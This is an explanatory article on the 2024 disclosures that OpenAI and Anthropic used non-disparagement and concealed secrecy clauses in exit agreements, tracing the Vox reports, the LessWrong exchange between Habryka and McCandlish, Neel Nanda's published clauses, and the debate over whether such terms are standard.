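# The 2024 disclosure of non-disparagement clauses in Anthropic severance agreements

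## Exit agreements and the OpenAI dispute of May 2024

American technology companies often offer departing employees money to sign a final contract. In 2024 two leading AI developers, first OpenAI and then Anthropic, drew criticism because some of these contracts included a promise never to criticise the company and never to reveal that promise. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a rival that former OpenAI staff founded with AI safety as its stated purpose. The Anthropic dispute began on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, when Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, alleged that Anthropic had used such terms too. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder who had come from OpenAI, replied for the company. Their readers had spent the previous weeks arguing about OpenAI, and much of what the two men wrote assumed knowledge of that case.

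### What leavers sign

A severance agreement is a contract that an employer offers a departing employee. The company pays money it does not otherwise owe, and in return the employee usually gives up any legal claims against the company and accepts some other terms. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against workplace discrimination, explains these agreements in its *Q&A-Understanding Waivers of Discrimination Claims in Employee Severance Agreements*. Like any contract, a severance agreement needs "consideration", which means something of value that the employee is not already entitled to. A lump sum worth a percentage of salary would qualify, but pay for holiday the employee has already earned would not.

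If a former employee disputes a waiver of discrimination claims, most courts also consider the circumstances of the signing, such as how long the person had to read the document and whether the employer encouraged or discouraged consulting a lawyer. Federal law gives workers aged 40 and over who waive age-discrimination claims at least 21 days to consider the offer and seven more to revoke a signature. These rules cover waivers of the right to sue, not promises of silence, but they are a fair guide to how much time and pressure a regulator considers reasonable.

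The two relevant "other terms" are the non-disclosure clause, which keeps stated information secret, and the non-disparagement clause, which is a promise not to say negative things about the other party, even if they are true. The Speak Out Act (2022), a US statute on sexual assault and harassment disputes, defines a non-disclosure clause as a duty not to disclose or discuss certain conduct, settlements or information. The U.S. Code defines a non-disparagement clause as a duty "not to make a negative statement about another party" that relates to the contract or dispute, and does not require the statement to be false. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that many courts also interpret "disparage" to include true statements. In one Georgia case, the appeal court upheld a judgment against former employees who had passed on accurate information about their old employer. Non-disparagement clauses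 often have no end date, according to the entry *nondisparagement clause* in IRMI's insurance glossary.

An engineer bound only by a non-disclosure clause, for example, cannot publish the test results of an unreleased model, but she can write an essay arguing that the company's published safety policy is weak. A non-disparagement clause would prohibit that essay, even if every fact in it came from the company's own website.

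In a mutual non-disparagement agreement, the company and the departing employee both promise not to disparage each other. A carve-out is an exception written into a clause, for example for reports to a regulator. Some exceptions apply regardless of what the contract says. According to the EEOC, no severance agreement can stop someone from filing a discrimination charge with the agency or helping its investigations. A company that regrets a clause can grant a release, which ends the signer's obligation, or it can promise not to enforce the clause. With only a promise, the contract still stands, and the signer has to judge how far to trust that promise.

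A non-disparagement clause is concealed when the signer may not reveal that it exists. Someone who has signed an ordinary clause can tell a journalist so, and the journalist will know to read nothing into her silence. Under a concealed clause, telling the journalist is itself a breach. Suppose twenty people leave a lab, all having signed concealed clauses, and eight of them think the lab is reckless. The public hears no criticism, just as it would if all twenty had left content. Former employees can still praise the company, so the public record is skewed in its favour. Current employees don't hear the criticism either, because the people who could warn them have promised not to.

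### The Vox reports

On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox broke the story of OpenAI's exit terms. Kelsey Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, wrote that she had seen the agreement, that it barred former staff from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging the secrecy obligation would violate it. Her article came out in the week when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned. The two had jointly led the team working on the control of future, much more capable AI. Leike's first public message was just "I resigned", and Piper offered the exit agreement as the reason why former staff in general said so little. (Leike himself criticised the company openly a few days later.)

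The penalty made the terms unusual even by Silicon Valley standards. According to Piper, departing employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares or similar units they had already earned. At OpenAI, this equity could be worth millions of dollars. Her one named example was Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024, according to Fortune (2024). He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it neared artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability in all areas. He left without signing and confirmed publicly that he had understood this would cost him what would probably have been a huge sum.

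OpenAI replied after publication that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Even if true, this is a weak defence, because a threat that is never carried out still pressures people who believe it. Sources close to OpenAI also told Piper that the assurance was a change from the policy as they had understood it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on X on 18 May. He repeated that the company had never clawed anything back and wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He acknowledged that earlier exit documents contained a provision on cancelling equity. He called this one of the few things that had genuinely embarrassed him in running OpenAI and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

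Four days later Piper published a second article in Vox, this time with the documents. A separation letter required departing employees with vested units to sign a release of claims within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, the head of personnel, had signed the letter. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the restrictive agreement itself. The incorporation documents of the company that held OpenAI's employee equity also contained the 60-day rule, and a clause allowing the company to reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion". Altman had signed the incorporation documents on 10 April 2023.

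Altman's statement that he did not know about the provision may be accurate, since a signature does not prove that a chief executive read every clause. But several senior people would each have had to miss the same very unusual term in documents that stated it plainly. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked whether Altman's account contradicted his signature. Kwon wrote in a leaked message to staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had caught it about a month earlier. By his account, the company knew of the problem some weeks before the press did.

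The documents also showed how OpenAI got people to sign. Departing employees had at most sixty days, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the offer expired after seven, which left little time to find a lawyer. One employee who asked for two more weeks was told that not signing could affect their equity and that "we're just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual". In an ordinary severance agreement, the company pays something extra, but Piper found that OpenAI's departing employees were only allowed to keep equity they had already earned. This is in tension with the rule that consideration must be something new. OpenAI could presumably have argued that the equity had been conditional from the start, because the incorporation documents made it so.

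One former employee refused the first agreement and took legal advice. OpenAI then sent him new papers. Under these, he would not lose his units if he refused to sign, but he would be shut out of future tender offers, the occasional events at which staff of a private company can sell their shares. For someone holding units in a company with no public stock listing, never being able to sell them is little different from losing them. The change did mean that Altman's assurance about clawbacks could remain literally true. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change.

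### The release

Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The same day, the company gave Vox a much fuller statement than its apology the previous weekend. It said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". On 23 May, OpenAI told former staff that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed, according to a message quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

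Piper considered this a huge step beyond the first apology because it was specific and OpenAI was contacting people itself. But she noted that the company had not promised to let everyone take part in share sales regardless of what they had signed or said.

Outsiders had no good way to tell how complete the release was, since anyone the company had not released was still bound to secrecy. On 30 May the LessWrong user aysja (2024) proposed a way around this in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. The name comes from the "warrant canary", a notice in which an internet company states that it has never received a secret government demand for its clients' data. If a demand arrives, the company takes the notice down, and readers can infer what happened without the company disclosing it.

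The version for OpenAI needed no notice posted in advance. It asked former employees who were free of the obligation to say so in public, and a spreadsheet recorded their answers. If Bob and Joe both report that they are free, Alice's silence becomes some evidence that she is not. By aysja's count, over 500 people might have signed the agreements, and only five had publicly reported a release. The post focused particularly on former staff who had moved into evaluating or regulating AI, among them Paul Christiano, then head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and Jade Leung, chief technology officer of its British counterpart. It did not establish that either had signed. The worry was that the public could not rely on evaluators who might be secretly barred from criticising a company they were evaluating.

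One commenter on the proposal objected that warrant canaries rely on limits to the US government's power to make people speak falsely, and that private contracts might have no such limits. A company could in principle write future agreements that required signers to claim to be free. The commenter still expected the canaries to work, finding it hard to imagine OpenAI suing someone for failing to lie, or succeeding if it did.

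Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee who had been under one of the agreements until shortly before, objected to aysja's reading of the contract. He argued that its ban on "interference" was meant to stop departing employees from poaching business relationships, and that aysja had stretched it to cover anything that might make OpenAI less valuable. He also doubted that evaluating AI systems usually involves disparaging anyone. But he agreed that issuing the agreements so widely had been highly inappropriate. Other commenters answered that a hidden conflict of interest does damage even if it never changes a decision, because outsiders cannot check whether it did. Their argument is more convincing, at least as applied to people whose job is to be independent.

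Few former employees publicly confirmed that they had been released, but this turned out to be weak evidence that the others were still bound. Piper reported that about half a dozen former employees she had known before the release had all since told her they were free. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email, apart from those with mutual agreements. People who had signed earlier did not reliably receive it but could get a release by writing to the personnel department. Hilton suggested that most leavers did not want their names attached to a controversy. One person who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 said the company had released them from non-disparagement but apparently not from secrecy, so announcing the release would have revealed the clause. It took another email to get permission to mention it.

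The emails also differed in what they granted. Some promised not to enforce the contract, stating that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". Others stated that the company "is releasing you" from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation provisions, but not from the rest of the agreement. A former OpenAI employee at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, pointed out that the original contract allowed changes only in writing signed by both sides, which left the legal status of an email unclear. The same person had been advised that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable, and thought that ordinary confidentiality, the labs' informal power over collaborators and friends still inside, and researchers' wish to look neutral did more than non-disparagement clauses to discourage criticism.

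The exception for mutual agreements received less attention in the press, but it raised questions about Anthropic. OpenAI did not name the people the exception covered. Hilton wrote that his "strong guess" was the original group that had left to found Anthropic, plus perhaps a handful of other senior people. Piper thought it included Sutskever and "likely" Anthropic's leadership. Another commenter asked whether Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark and Sam McCandlish, all Anthropic cofounders, were therefore still bound. Nobody in the discussion produced an agreement to support these guesses. If they were correct, Anthropic's leaders were still obliged not to criticise OpenAI.

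That concerned what Anthropic's founders might have promised OpenAI and left open what Anthropic had asked of its own departing staff. Any lab could have combined the same two clauses, and a lack of complaints from its former employees would not have ruled that out. In June 2024, nobody outside the other labs could say whether they had.

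## The exchange on LessWrong in summer 2024

Around the start of July 2024, Habryka wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign concealed non-disparagement agreements similar to OpenAI's. He said he was confident of this from private information that he could not share. According to him, Anthropic had offered at least one employee a "significant financial incentive" to promise never to say anything bad about the company, or anything that might hurt its business, and never to tell anyone about the promise. He called this sad, particularly in a company that claims to prioritise safety and to be accountable to its own employees.

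Habryka knew of no case in which Anthropic had withheld vested equity, but he thought the effect on public discussion was similarly bad. One commenter objected that paying people to promise is "hugely different" from making them lose money if they refuse. The commenter is right about the person deciding whether to sign, who is no poorer after turning down a cash offer. The difference matters less to everyone else, because a concealed clause keeps criticism from them however the company got the signature. But more people would presumably sign under threat, so OpenAI's terms probably silenced a larger share of the people who left.

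The post originally said that Anthropic had asked "employees" to sign, and thezvi reprinted that wording in *AI #71*, an issue of a weekly newsletter on AI. A full-time Anthropic employee took it to mean all employees and was confused. Habryka apologised for the ambiguity, explained that he had meant at least one person, and added the words "at least some" to the post.

Habryka gave outsiders very little to check. He used "employee" to mean both current and former staff, a deliberately broad category meant to protect his sources. When someone asked for his best guess at how often Anthropic had used these agreements, he declined because the answer might give too much away. Another commenter, who opposed Anthropic's work but wanted people to be able to trust each other's promises, worried that the source had broken a promise of secrecy. Habryka would not confirm or deny that his source was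 bound by a secrecy agreement. A later reply suggested that breaking a secret agreement is easier to excuse if you correctly expect the company to withdraw it once it becomes public.

In Habryka's favour, he made the claim under his own name, and it was specific enough for Anthropic to deny if it was false. He later referred to "the agreements that I have seen", so he had apparently read some himself.

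### What other staff could rule out

The full-time employee had read their contract carefully before signing, and again a few days before commenting, and was fairly sure it contained no such clause. Another commenter replied that OpenAI's current staff would not have known about their company's clause either. OpenAI put it in the papers people received when they left, so an employment contract was mostly the wrong document to check. A second current employee wrote that Anthropic had never offered them such an agreement and that they would refuse one that barred them from disclosing its existence. They, too, had not yet left the company, which is when such an agreement would normally be offered.

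Accounts from former employees were stronger evidence. One wrote that he had left in June 2023 and was not under any such agreement. A commenter pointed out that he could still have been offered one, since Kokotajlo was not under OpenAI's agreement either, having refused to sign it. The former employee then confirmed that Anthropic had not offered him an agreement or any incentive to sign one. So the practice did not apply to everyone who left. thezvi drew the same conclusion and added that nobody knew how common it was.

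More denials like this would not have shown how common the clauses were, because people still bound by a concealed clause could not safely reply. The answers were therefore certain to come mainly from people who had not signed one.

### McCandlish's first statement

McCandlish began by replying that Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity, and that nobody had ever risked losing vested equity for criticising the company (*All of Sam McCandlish's Comments*, LessWrong). Habryka had not alleged otherwise, but the denial was still useful because he could only say that he had heard of no such threat, while McCandlish, a cofounder, ruled it out.

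The comment came from a new, unverified account. Another user pointed this out and linked to a 4 July 2024 post on X in which Jack Clark, also an Anthropic cofounder, confirmed that the comment was the company's official position. This mattered to former employees, who needed to know that Anthropic stood behind the promises in the comment before relying on them.

McCandlish's main admission was that Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms "by default in severance agreements", and also in some employment contracts outside the United States. This went further than Habryka's allegation of at least one case, but McCandlish did not mention the secrecy. The user aysja, who had proposed the canaries for OpenAI, wrote that the statement seemed to answer Habryka without addressing his two main points, the concealment and the financial pressure to sign. Aysja asked whether non-disclosure clauses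 covered these agreements, whether Anthropic had presented the agreements to every departing employee or only to some, and, if only to some, how it had chosen them.

McCandlish had called the severance agreements and foreign contracts "narrow cases". Habryka objected that a term included by default in every severance agreement is the opposite of narrow. Another commenter replied that companies usually offer severance only to people they dismiss or lay off. The man who left in June 2023, presumably by choice, had not been offered severance. Habryka conceded that the commenter's point made McCandlish's description substantially more accurate, and asked whether Anthropic had also offered severance to people who resigned, and under what conditions. McCandlish's next reply did not answer the question, so it is unclear whether the default term applied to a large share of departures or only a handful.

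Habryka wrote that it would have been very weird to impose such a clause at the start of employment, and that not even OpenAI had done so. He seems to have missed that McCandlish had just admitted to something close to this for some staff outside the US. Those employees could have found the clause by reading their contracts, so the full-time employee's check had some relevance.

McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had recognised that its routine use of these terms "conflicts with our mission", and that since 1 June it had been going through its standard agreements and removing the terms. He gave no completion date. Changing these templates would affect the agreements offered to later employees, but not those already signed.

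### What former staff could now say

McCandlish told people who had already signed that they were free to say so, and that Anthropic would "not enforce the non-disparagement agreement" if they wanted to raise concerns about safety at the company. Neither statement released them from the agreement.

The permission lets a former employee disclose the non-disparagement clause but not criticise the company. McCandlish did not extend it to the rest of the agreement, such as the sum the employee received. The promise on safety does give her some room to criticise Anthropic, to the extent that she trusts the company to keep it.

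McCandlish did not define "safety" when he promised that Anthropic would not enforce the clause against people who raised safety concerns. A former employee who thinks Anthropic released a model without adequate testing can publish that and rely on the promise. If she complains that a manager bullied the staff, the clause still applies and Anthropic could in principle enforce it. Complaints about lobbying on AI laws or the independence of the board are harder to classify, because many LessWrong readers would count them as safety issues and a company lawyer might not.

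He also called such criticism "feedback" that Anthropic welcomed. The more natural reading of this includes public criticism, since a promise not to sue people over private complaints to their former employer would be worth very little. But the word might suggest only private complaints, so a cautious signer might have wanted this spelled out.

Neel Nanda, a researcher in interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), confirmed that he had signed a concealed non-disparagement clause when he left Anthropic in mid-2022. He did so in *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, his page of short posts on the forum. He asked McCandlish whether Anthropic would keep enforcing the old agreements on everything except safety. He wrote that if the company thought it wrong to ask future employees for such agreements, surely it should want to release past ones too.

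After the thread began, Nanda had asked Anthropic to release him, and it released him from both the non-disparagement clause and the secrecy requirement. He took this as a good sign but noted that the company's position on other people remained unclear. In his second comment, McCandlish gave an HR email address for signers with concerns. Nanda encouraged people in his situation to write in, though he could not guarantee that Anthropic would release everyone. Signers might therefore get a full release by asking, but Anthropic did not announce one for former staff as a group.

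In the second comment, McCandlish also wrote that Anthropic would continue to honour all of its own non-disparagement and non-disclosure obligations, including those in mutual agreements. Presumably, if Anthropic had promised not to disparage a former employee, it would keep that promise even though the employee could now talk about having signed. OpenAI, by contrast, had left mutual agreements out of its release.

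### The dispute over "unclear"

The sharpest argument began when McCandlish wrote that signers were free to say they had signed and added, in parentheses, that Anthropic regretted that "some previous agreements were unclear on this point". Habryka replied that, as far as he could tell, the parenthetical remark was "a straightforward lie". He was very confident that Anthropic had asked at least one employee to sign an agreement that plainly prohibited any mention of the non-disparagement clause. He had seen no ambiguity in the agreements he had read, and he asked McCandlish to explain what he had meant.

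Nanda supported Habryka on the facts. His own agreement was "very explicit" that he could not discuss its existence or terms, and he saw no way he could be misinterpreting it. He also did not think he was the person in Habryka's original post. If he was right about that, Anthropic had offered concealed clauses to at least two people.

Nanda was more charitable about the motive. In a later edit he wrote that it would not massively surprise him if McCandlish hadn't known about the clause. In another reply, a commenter guessed that McCandlish was genuinely confused and that Anthropic also had non-disparagement agreements without a secrecy requirement.

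In his second comment, McCandlish said Anthropic was not claiming that it had "never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement", but that everyone could now talk about having signed one, whether or not a non-disclosure clause had previously prevented it. Habryka complained that this still did not answer him. He thought the word "unclear" had strongly implied that no agreement contained an unambiguous secrecy clause, and he wanted McCandlish to confirm on the record that some did. One user told Habryka that he had already won, and that a spokesperson who writes "unclear" in this way is not lying. In another reply, someone offered to bet on how a randomly selected reader would understand the sentence.

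That bet would probably have succeeded. McCandlish's sentence is literally compatible with Nanda's testimony, because "some" agreements may have been unclear while others contained an explicit ban. But it was misleading, because he expressed regret for vagueness when the complaint was about a deliberate prohibition. Someone who read only his first statement would wrongly conclude that Anthropic's worst fault had been careless drafting.

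Whether the statement was a lie depends on what McCandlish knew when he wrote it, and nobody in the thread produced evidence about that. Nanda's suggestion is plausible, since a cofounder may not have read every departing employee's papers. It excuses McCandlish more than it excuses Anthropic, because Clark had confirmed the statement as the official position and the company could have checked its signed agreements before publishing it.

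The second comment corrected the false impression grudgingly. Saying that the company is not claiming that it never did something is an indirect way of saying yes, and the phrase "regardless of whether there was a non-disclosure" avoids the admission again. The caution may have had a legal reason, since Nanda's agreement required both sides to keep its existence secret and Anthropic may have owed other signers the same secrecy. But a general yes would not have identified any of them. By then the fact did not depend on McCandlish's word, because Nanda had described his own clause first-hand and Anthropic had released him from it.

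### Whether Anthropic spoke too late

One commenter asked why Anthropic had taken so long to reveal that it used non-disparagement agreements as standard and was planning to stop. The commenter argued that it should have done so when the OpenAI story broke, before Habryka had drawn attention to Anthropic. Habryka replied that the commenter had left out the concealment, which he considered much more insidious than the non-disparagement clauses and responsible for much of the harm at OpenAI.

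A commenter who ran a startup defended the company, arguing that these clauses had attracted little attention until very recently, that legal changes take time, and that the problem at Anthropic was much smaller than at OpenAI. McCandlish's dates give this defense some support. If the company began removing the terms on 1 June, it started about a month before Habryka's post, so the post cannot have caused the revision. McCandlish is the only source for this date, but there is no particular reason to doubt it. The OpenAI scandal is a more likely cause, since the first Vox report had appeared about two weeks before 1 June.

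This defence is more convincing for the contract templates than for the silence towards people who had already signed. Revising standard agreements in several countries can take lawyers a month, but Anthropic needed only a paragraph to tell former staff that they could say they had signed, and McCandlish did that in a forum comment. OpenAI had announced a much broader release within a week of the first Vox report. Nanda's experience also counts against Anthropic. He had left two years earlier, and he got his release by asking for it after the thread had started. The company had apparently not told him before then that he was free to speak, whatever it was revising in June.

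McCandlish presented the change as one of several departures from standard corporate practice, alongside an internal line for anonymous reports. He did not deny that outside pressure had played a part, and he asked readers to "keep up the pressure" on Anthropic and other AI developers. The LessWrong user Zach Stein-Perlman responded with a list of further demands, including that Anthropic publish the agreement for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors. He also said that if he were in charge of Anthropic, he wouldn't use non-disparagement clauses.

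## The one agreement made public, and whether its terms were ordinary

When a reader asked Nanda for the terms of his agreement with Anthropic, he posted the wording of its two disputed clauses. No other Anthropic severance agreement has become public. The wording allows a closer comparison with OpenAI's terms and a partial test of the claim that Anthropic had only used what any startup's lawyers would have supplied.

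### What Nanda signed

Nanda left Anthropic after six months. The company paid him cash for signing and did not threaten to take away anything he had already earned, though he had no equity to lose. It also paid for an independent lawyer, who explained the agreement to him and negotiated some changes. Anthropic recommended this lawyer but was willing to pay for one he chose himself. Nanda considered this ethical and, as far as he knew, quite unusual. It may be less unusual in Britain, whose employment law the agreement cites. An employee there cannot validly sign away most statutory claims without independent advice, and employers often pay for it. But the agreement calls Nanda a "Consultant", so that rule may not have applied to him.

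In the non-disparagement clause, each side promises not to make or publish any "disparaging or untrue" remark about the other, or about its directors, officers or employees, so even a true remark breaks the promise if it is disparaging. Nanda may still report a crime to the police or a regulatory breach to a regulator, help with an investigation, and make a "protected disclosure", the British legal term for whistleblowing, under the UK's Employment Rights Act 1996. Protected disclosures are reports in the public interest about matters such as crimes, breaches of legal duties and dangers to health or safety. A report to the employer or a regulator qualifies much more easily than one to the press. The Act already voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure, so Anthropic gave up nothing by allowing these disclosures.

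The non-disclosure clause requires both sides to keep secret the agreement's terms and existence, and the circumstances that led to Nanda's departure. It has some standard legal exceptions and two narrow ones that Nanda requested. He did not publish those two, but he didn't think they changed anything. For two years, then, Nanda was bound not to criticise Anthropic, and not to mention that promise to people who asked his opinion of the company.

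After Anthropic released him from both clauses, he said he had nothing very disparaging to say. He was broadly a fan of the company, had recommended its safety and interpretability jobs to friends, and would seriously consider going back. His main criticism was that Anthropic seemed willing to advance AI capabilities, and so worsen the race between developers, without explaining its position clearly in public. He was also somewhat sad about public comments by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which he had understood to mean that it was too early to regulate AI. These criticisms are mild, but a cautious person would not have published them under a clause barring any disparaging remark about the company or its directors.

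Nanda is a more credible witness to the secrecy because he had no apparent grudge against Anthropic. He did not think the company had acted that badly, and he urged people to read what had happened before judging it. Even with a paid lawyer and no threat against him, he gave up the right to criticise a leading AI lab without seriously considering turning the agreement down. He admitted that he had undervalued his ability to speak freely, but he wasn't sure what he would do if he could choose again.

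The wording of the clauses Nanda published supports his belief that he was not the person in Habryka's original post. Habryka had described a promise that also covered anything that might hurt Anthropic's business, and these clauses contain nothing like that. Either Habryka was paraphrasing loosely or at least one other person signed broader terms.

### How the terms compare with OpenAI's

| | Nanda's agreement with Anthropic | OpenAI's standard exit agreement |
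|---|---|---|
| Money at stake | A cash payment for signing | Vested equity, often worth millions of dollars |
| Who promises not to disparage | Both sides | The employee |
| Secrecy | The agreement's terms and existence | The agreement's terms and the sum paid, "now and forever" |
| Exceptions | Protected disclosures, reports to police and regulators, investigations | None in the passages that critics quoted |
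| Legal advice | Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer | Some people had seven days to sign, which left little time to find a lawyer |
| Cost of refusing | The cash payment | By OpenAI's account to leavers, the equity or the chance to sell it |

Nanda got much better treatment than OpenAI's departing employees on money and legal advice, the two things that had made OpenAI's conduct look coercive. The penalties seem to have differed too. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quotes terms that made a former employee who breached them liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit, so a critical blog post could in principle have bankrupted its author. Nanda published no comparable term, although Anthropic could presumably have sued him for ordinary breach of contract.

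The exceptions matter less than they appear to in the table. Anthropic's exceptions mostly covered reports that the law protects anyway, and US law would also have protected some reports by OpenAI's former staff regardless of their contracts. Neither set of terms allowed the most common kind of criticism, which is arguing in public that a lab is doing something legal but unwise.

Nanda's agreement was at least as strict as OpenAI's in two respects. Its non-disparagement clause covered any disparaging remark, whereas OpenAI's prohibited only disparaging statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". Nanda's non-disclosure clause also explicitly covered the agreement's existence, and OpenAI's former staff could not acknowledge their agreements either.

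The mutual promise helped Nanda by barring Anthropic from disparaging him to a future employer, but the public heard less from both sides. It would have worked against Nanda if Anthropic had copied OpenAI's release, which excluded mutual agreements and so would have left him bound.

All this evidence comes from one document, and there are good reasons to think it was not typical. Nanda was a consultant who stayed for six months, held no equity and signed under British law when Anthropic was about a year old. His lawyer had also negotiated parts of the text, so the first draft may have been harsher. An American engineer who had a large equity stake and was dismissed in 2024 after three years could have signed something quite different. McCandlish did not publish the default text of Anthropic's severance agreements.

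### What secrecy does to silence

The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate how much concealed clauses can distort what people conclude from silence.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab has a serious hidden problem. If the problem exists, ten former employees know about it, and each would have a 20% chance of speaking up if free to. Nobody has spoken up. How worried should the reader still be?

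If all ten are free, the chance that a real problem would produce total silence is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.107. If there is no problem, silence is certain. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

0.2 × 0.107 / (0.2 × 0.107 + 0.8) ≈ 0.026.

The reader's estimate should fall from 20% to about 2.6%, so the silence is very reassuring. If five of the ten have secretly promised not to speak, only the other five could have reported a problem. The chance of silence despite a problem then rises to about 0.33, and the estimate should fall only to about 7.6%. If all ten have promised, their silence is not evidence either way, and the estimate should stay at 20%.

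A reader who knows how many people have signed can make this correction. If the clauses are secret, a reader will probably assume that everyone is free to criticize the company and estimate 2.6%, which is about a third of the correct figure in the second case and about an eighth in the third.

Concealment also hurts labs that never use such clauses. Suppose the reader knows that concealed clauses exist and thinks it equally likely that all ten people have signed one or that none have. Their silence should then lower her estimate only to about 12%. A lab whose former staff are all free to speak and content deserves an estimate of 2.6%, but the reader can't justify going that low unless they say publicly that they are free to speak.

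The calculation assumes that the ten decide independently, that nobody raises a false alarm, and that people who have signed never speak. The first assumption is the least realistic, because former colleagues talk to each other. If they tend to speak up or stay quiet together, silence is weaker evidence than calculated, even when everyone is free to speak. The third assumption makes silence look like weaker evidence than it is, because a few signers would probably break their promise if the problem were bad enough.

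### The defence that everyone does it

The startup founder who had defended Anthropic's timing also defended the clauses themselves. An investor's personnel team and a law firm, both well regarded, had given him templates for severance letters that contained non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses. The first three templates he found on Google contained both clauses too. He had also asked Claude, which estimated that 70–80% of startups use non-disparagement clauses and 80–90% use confidentiality clauses. That estimate is weak evidence, especially since Anthropic makes Claude, but other people had a similar impression. Leonhardt (2023), in *Non-disparagement agreements aren’t gag orders, but they are fairly standard during layoffs*, had described the practice as normal well before the dispute. In May 2024, someone who drafts employment agreements professionally told the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz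 that they would be surprised if Anthropic did not use non-disparagement clauses too.

The founder's explanation of why companies want these terms is reasonable. People who are dismissed often have a warped or incomplete idea of why it happened, and the company may be unable to correct the story in public without risking a lawsuit or revealing confidential facts about other employees. Severance buys the company protection from legal claims, which cost money to fight even when they have no merit, and the non-disparagement clause gives similar protection to its reputation. The confidentiality clause is meant to stop other employees from learning what someone received and demanding the same. On this account, the non-disparagement clause is hidden because the confidentiality clause covers the whole agreement, not because anyone set out to hide it.

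Many concealed clauses probably come about this way. But the template the founder quoted is milder than what Nanda signed, at least on secrecy. It keeps the "terms and contents" of the letter confidential, so a former employee could apparently still tell a journalist that she had signed a severance agreement and could not discuss it, which Nanda was not allowed to say.

The founder's reasons also justify much less than these clauses usually cover. Another commenter on LessWrong accepted that a company might fairly pay someone not to complain about being fired, but thought a narrower contract would be enough. It would let the person disclose the deal and, years later, criticise the company if public information convinced them it was doing something wrong. That seems right, because a company can keep severance sums private without hiding a promise of silence, and it can prevent a quarrel over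 a dismissal without a lifelong ban on criticising its safety policy.

LessWrong users had already had a similar argument about Wave, a money-transfer company in West Africa. Lincoln Quirk, one of its founders, had disclosed that its severance terms included both kinds of clause. He said that in a few cases they had kept people from saying "(unfair) bad things" about Wave. Outsiders can't judge whether those things were unfair, because they never heard them.

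Ruby, a LessWrong user, then published a discussion with two others about whether it matters that everybody else uses such clauses. One participant imagined 99 startups that use them and a hundredth that doesn't. If people assume that anyone who refuses to sign must hate the company, the hundredth startup plays fair while its rivals do not, and only its faults become public. Another suggested judging the harm separately from the blame. Even a common clause distorts what people hear about an employer, but a founder who copied it from a template without thinking deserves less blame than one who had a reason to reconsider and kept it. How the company responds once someone points out the problem also matters. Anthropic does fairly well on its response, because McCandlish called the terms standard but also conceded that they conflicted with the company's mission.

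The reply to the defence is that Anthropic asks for more trust than an ordinary startup. Habryka's original complaint was partly that the company presented itself as accountable to its own employees. Staff cannot hold a company to account if the people who know most about its failings have taken money to keep quiet, even if every other company in San Francisco uses the same terms. The argument about the hundredth startup is also weaker here, because Anthropic wanted to push its competitors towards better safety practices by adopting them first, which usually involves some disadvantage.

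In *AI #72*, Zvi Mowshowitz took a position between the two sides. He thought it reasonably normal for a business to ask people it had fired to sign non-disparagement agreements in return for severance, as long as they could disclose the agreements and safety was an exception. Nanda's agreement did not allow disclosure, and it made an exception for safety only to the extent that whistleblowing law covers it. The clauses that remained after McCandlish's statement came much closer to meeting Mowshowitz's conditions than the agreements people had signed.

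Even then he worried that Anthropic would decide a criticism "wasn't safety" when it was angry with the critic. McCandlish's undefined promise allowed for this, and Anthropic could have disputed whether a criticism like Nanda's, who was disappointed with the company's comments on regulation, was about safety.

### Whether anyone asked for the clause to go

One commenter had considered in advance which facts would make Anthropic's conduct better or worse. The commenter would think it somewhat less bad if a lawyer had put the clauses in a first draft unprompted and no employee had ever objected, but would still think Anthropic should have caught the mistake. The commenter would think it quite bad if the company's leaders had asked for the clauses or chosen their form, and similarly bad if they had insisted on keeping a clause a departing employee wanted removed.

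Nanda negotiated other parts of the agreement but did not object to the concealed non-disparagement clause, so his case does not show whether Anthropic would have dropped it.

In late 2025 Mikhail Samin, a critic who was arguing that Anthropic's staff should not trust its leadership, reported that at least one employee had objected to the non-disparagement agreement and that Anthropic had refused to drop it. He relied on unnamed sources and gave no date or details, and the claim supported his argument, so it deserves less weight than Nanda's first-hand account. If it is true, someone at Anthropic heard an objection to the clause and decided to keep the clause anyway, so it was not simply boilerplate that nobody had noticed.

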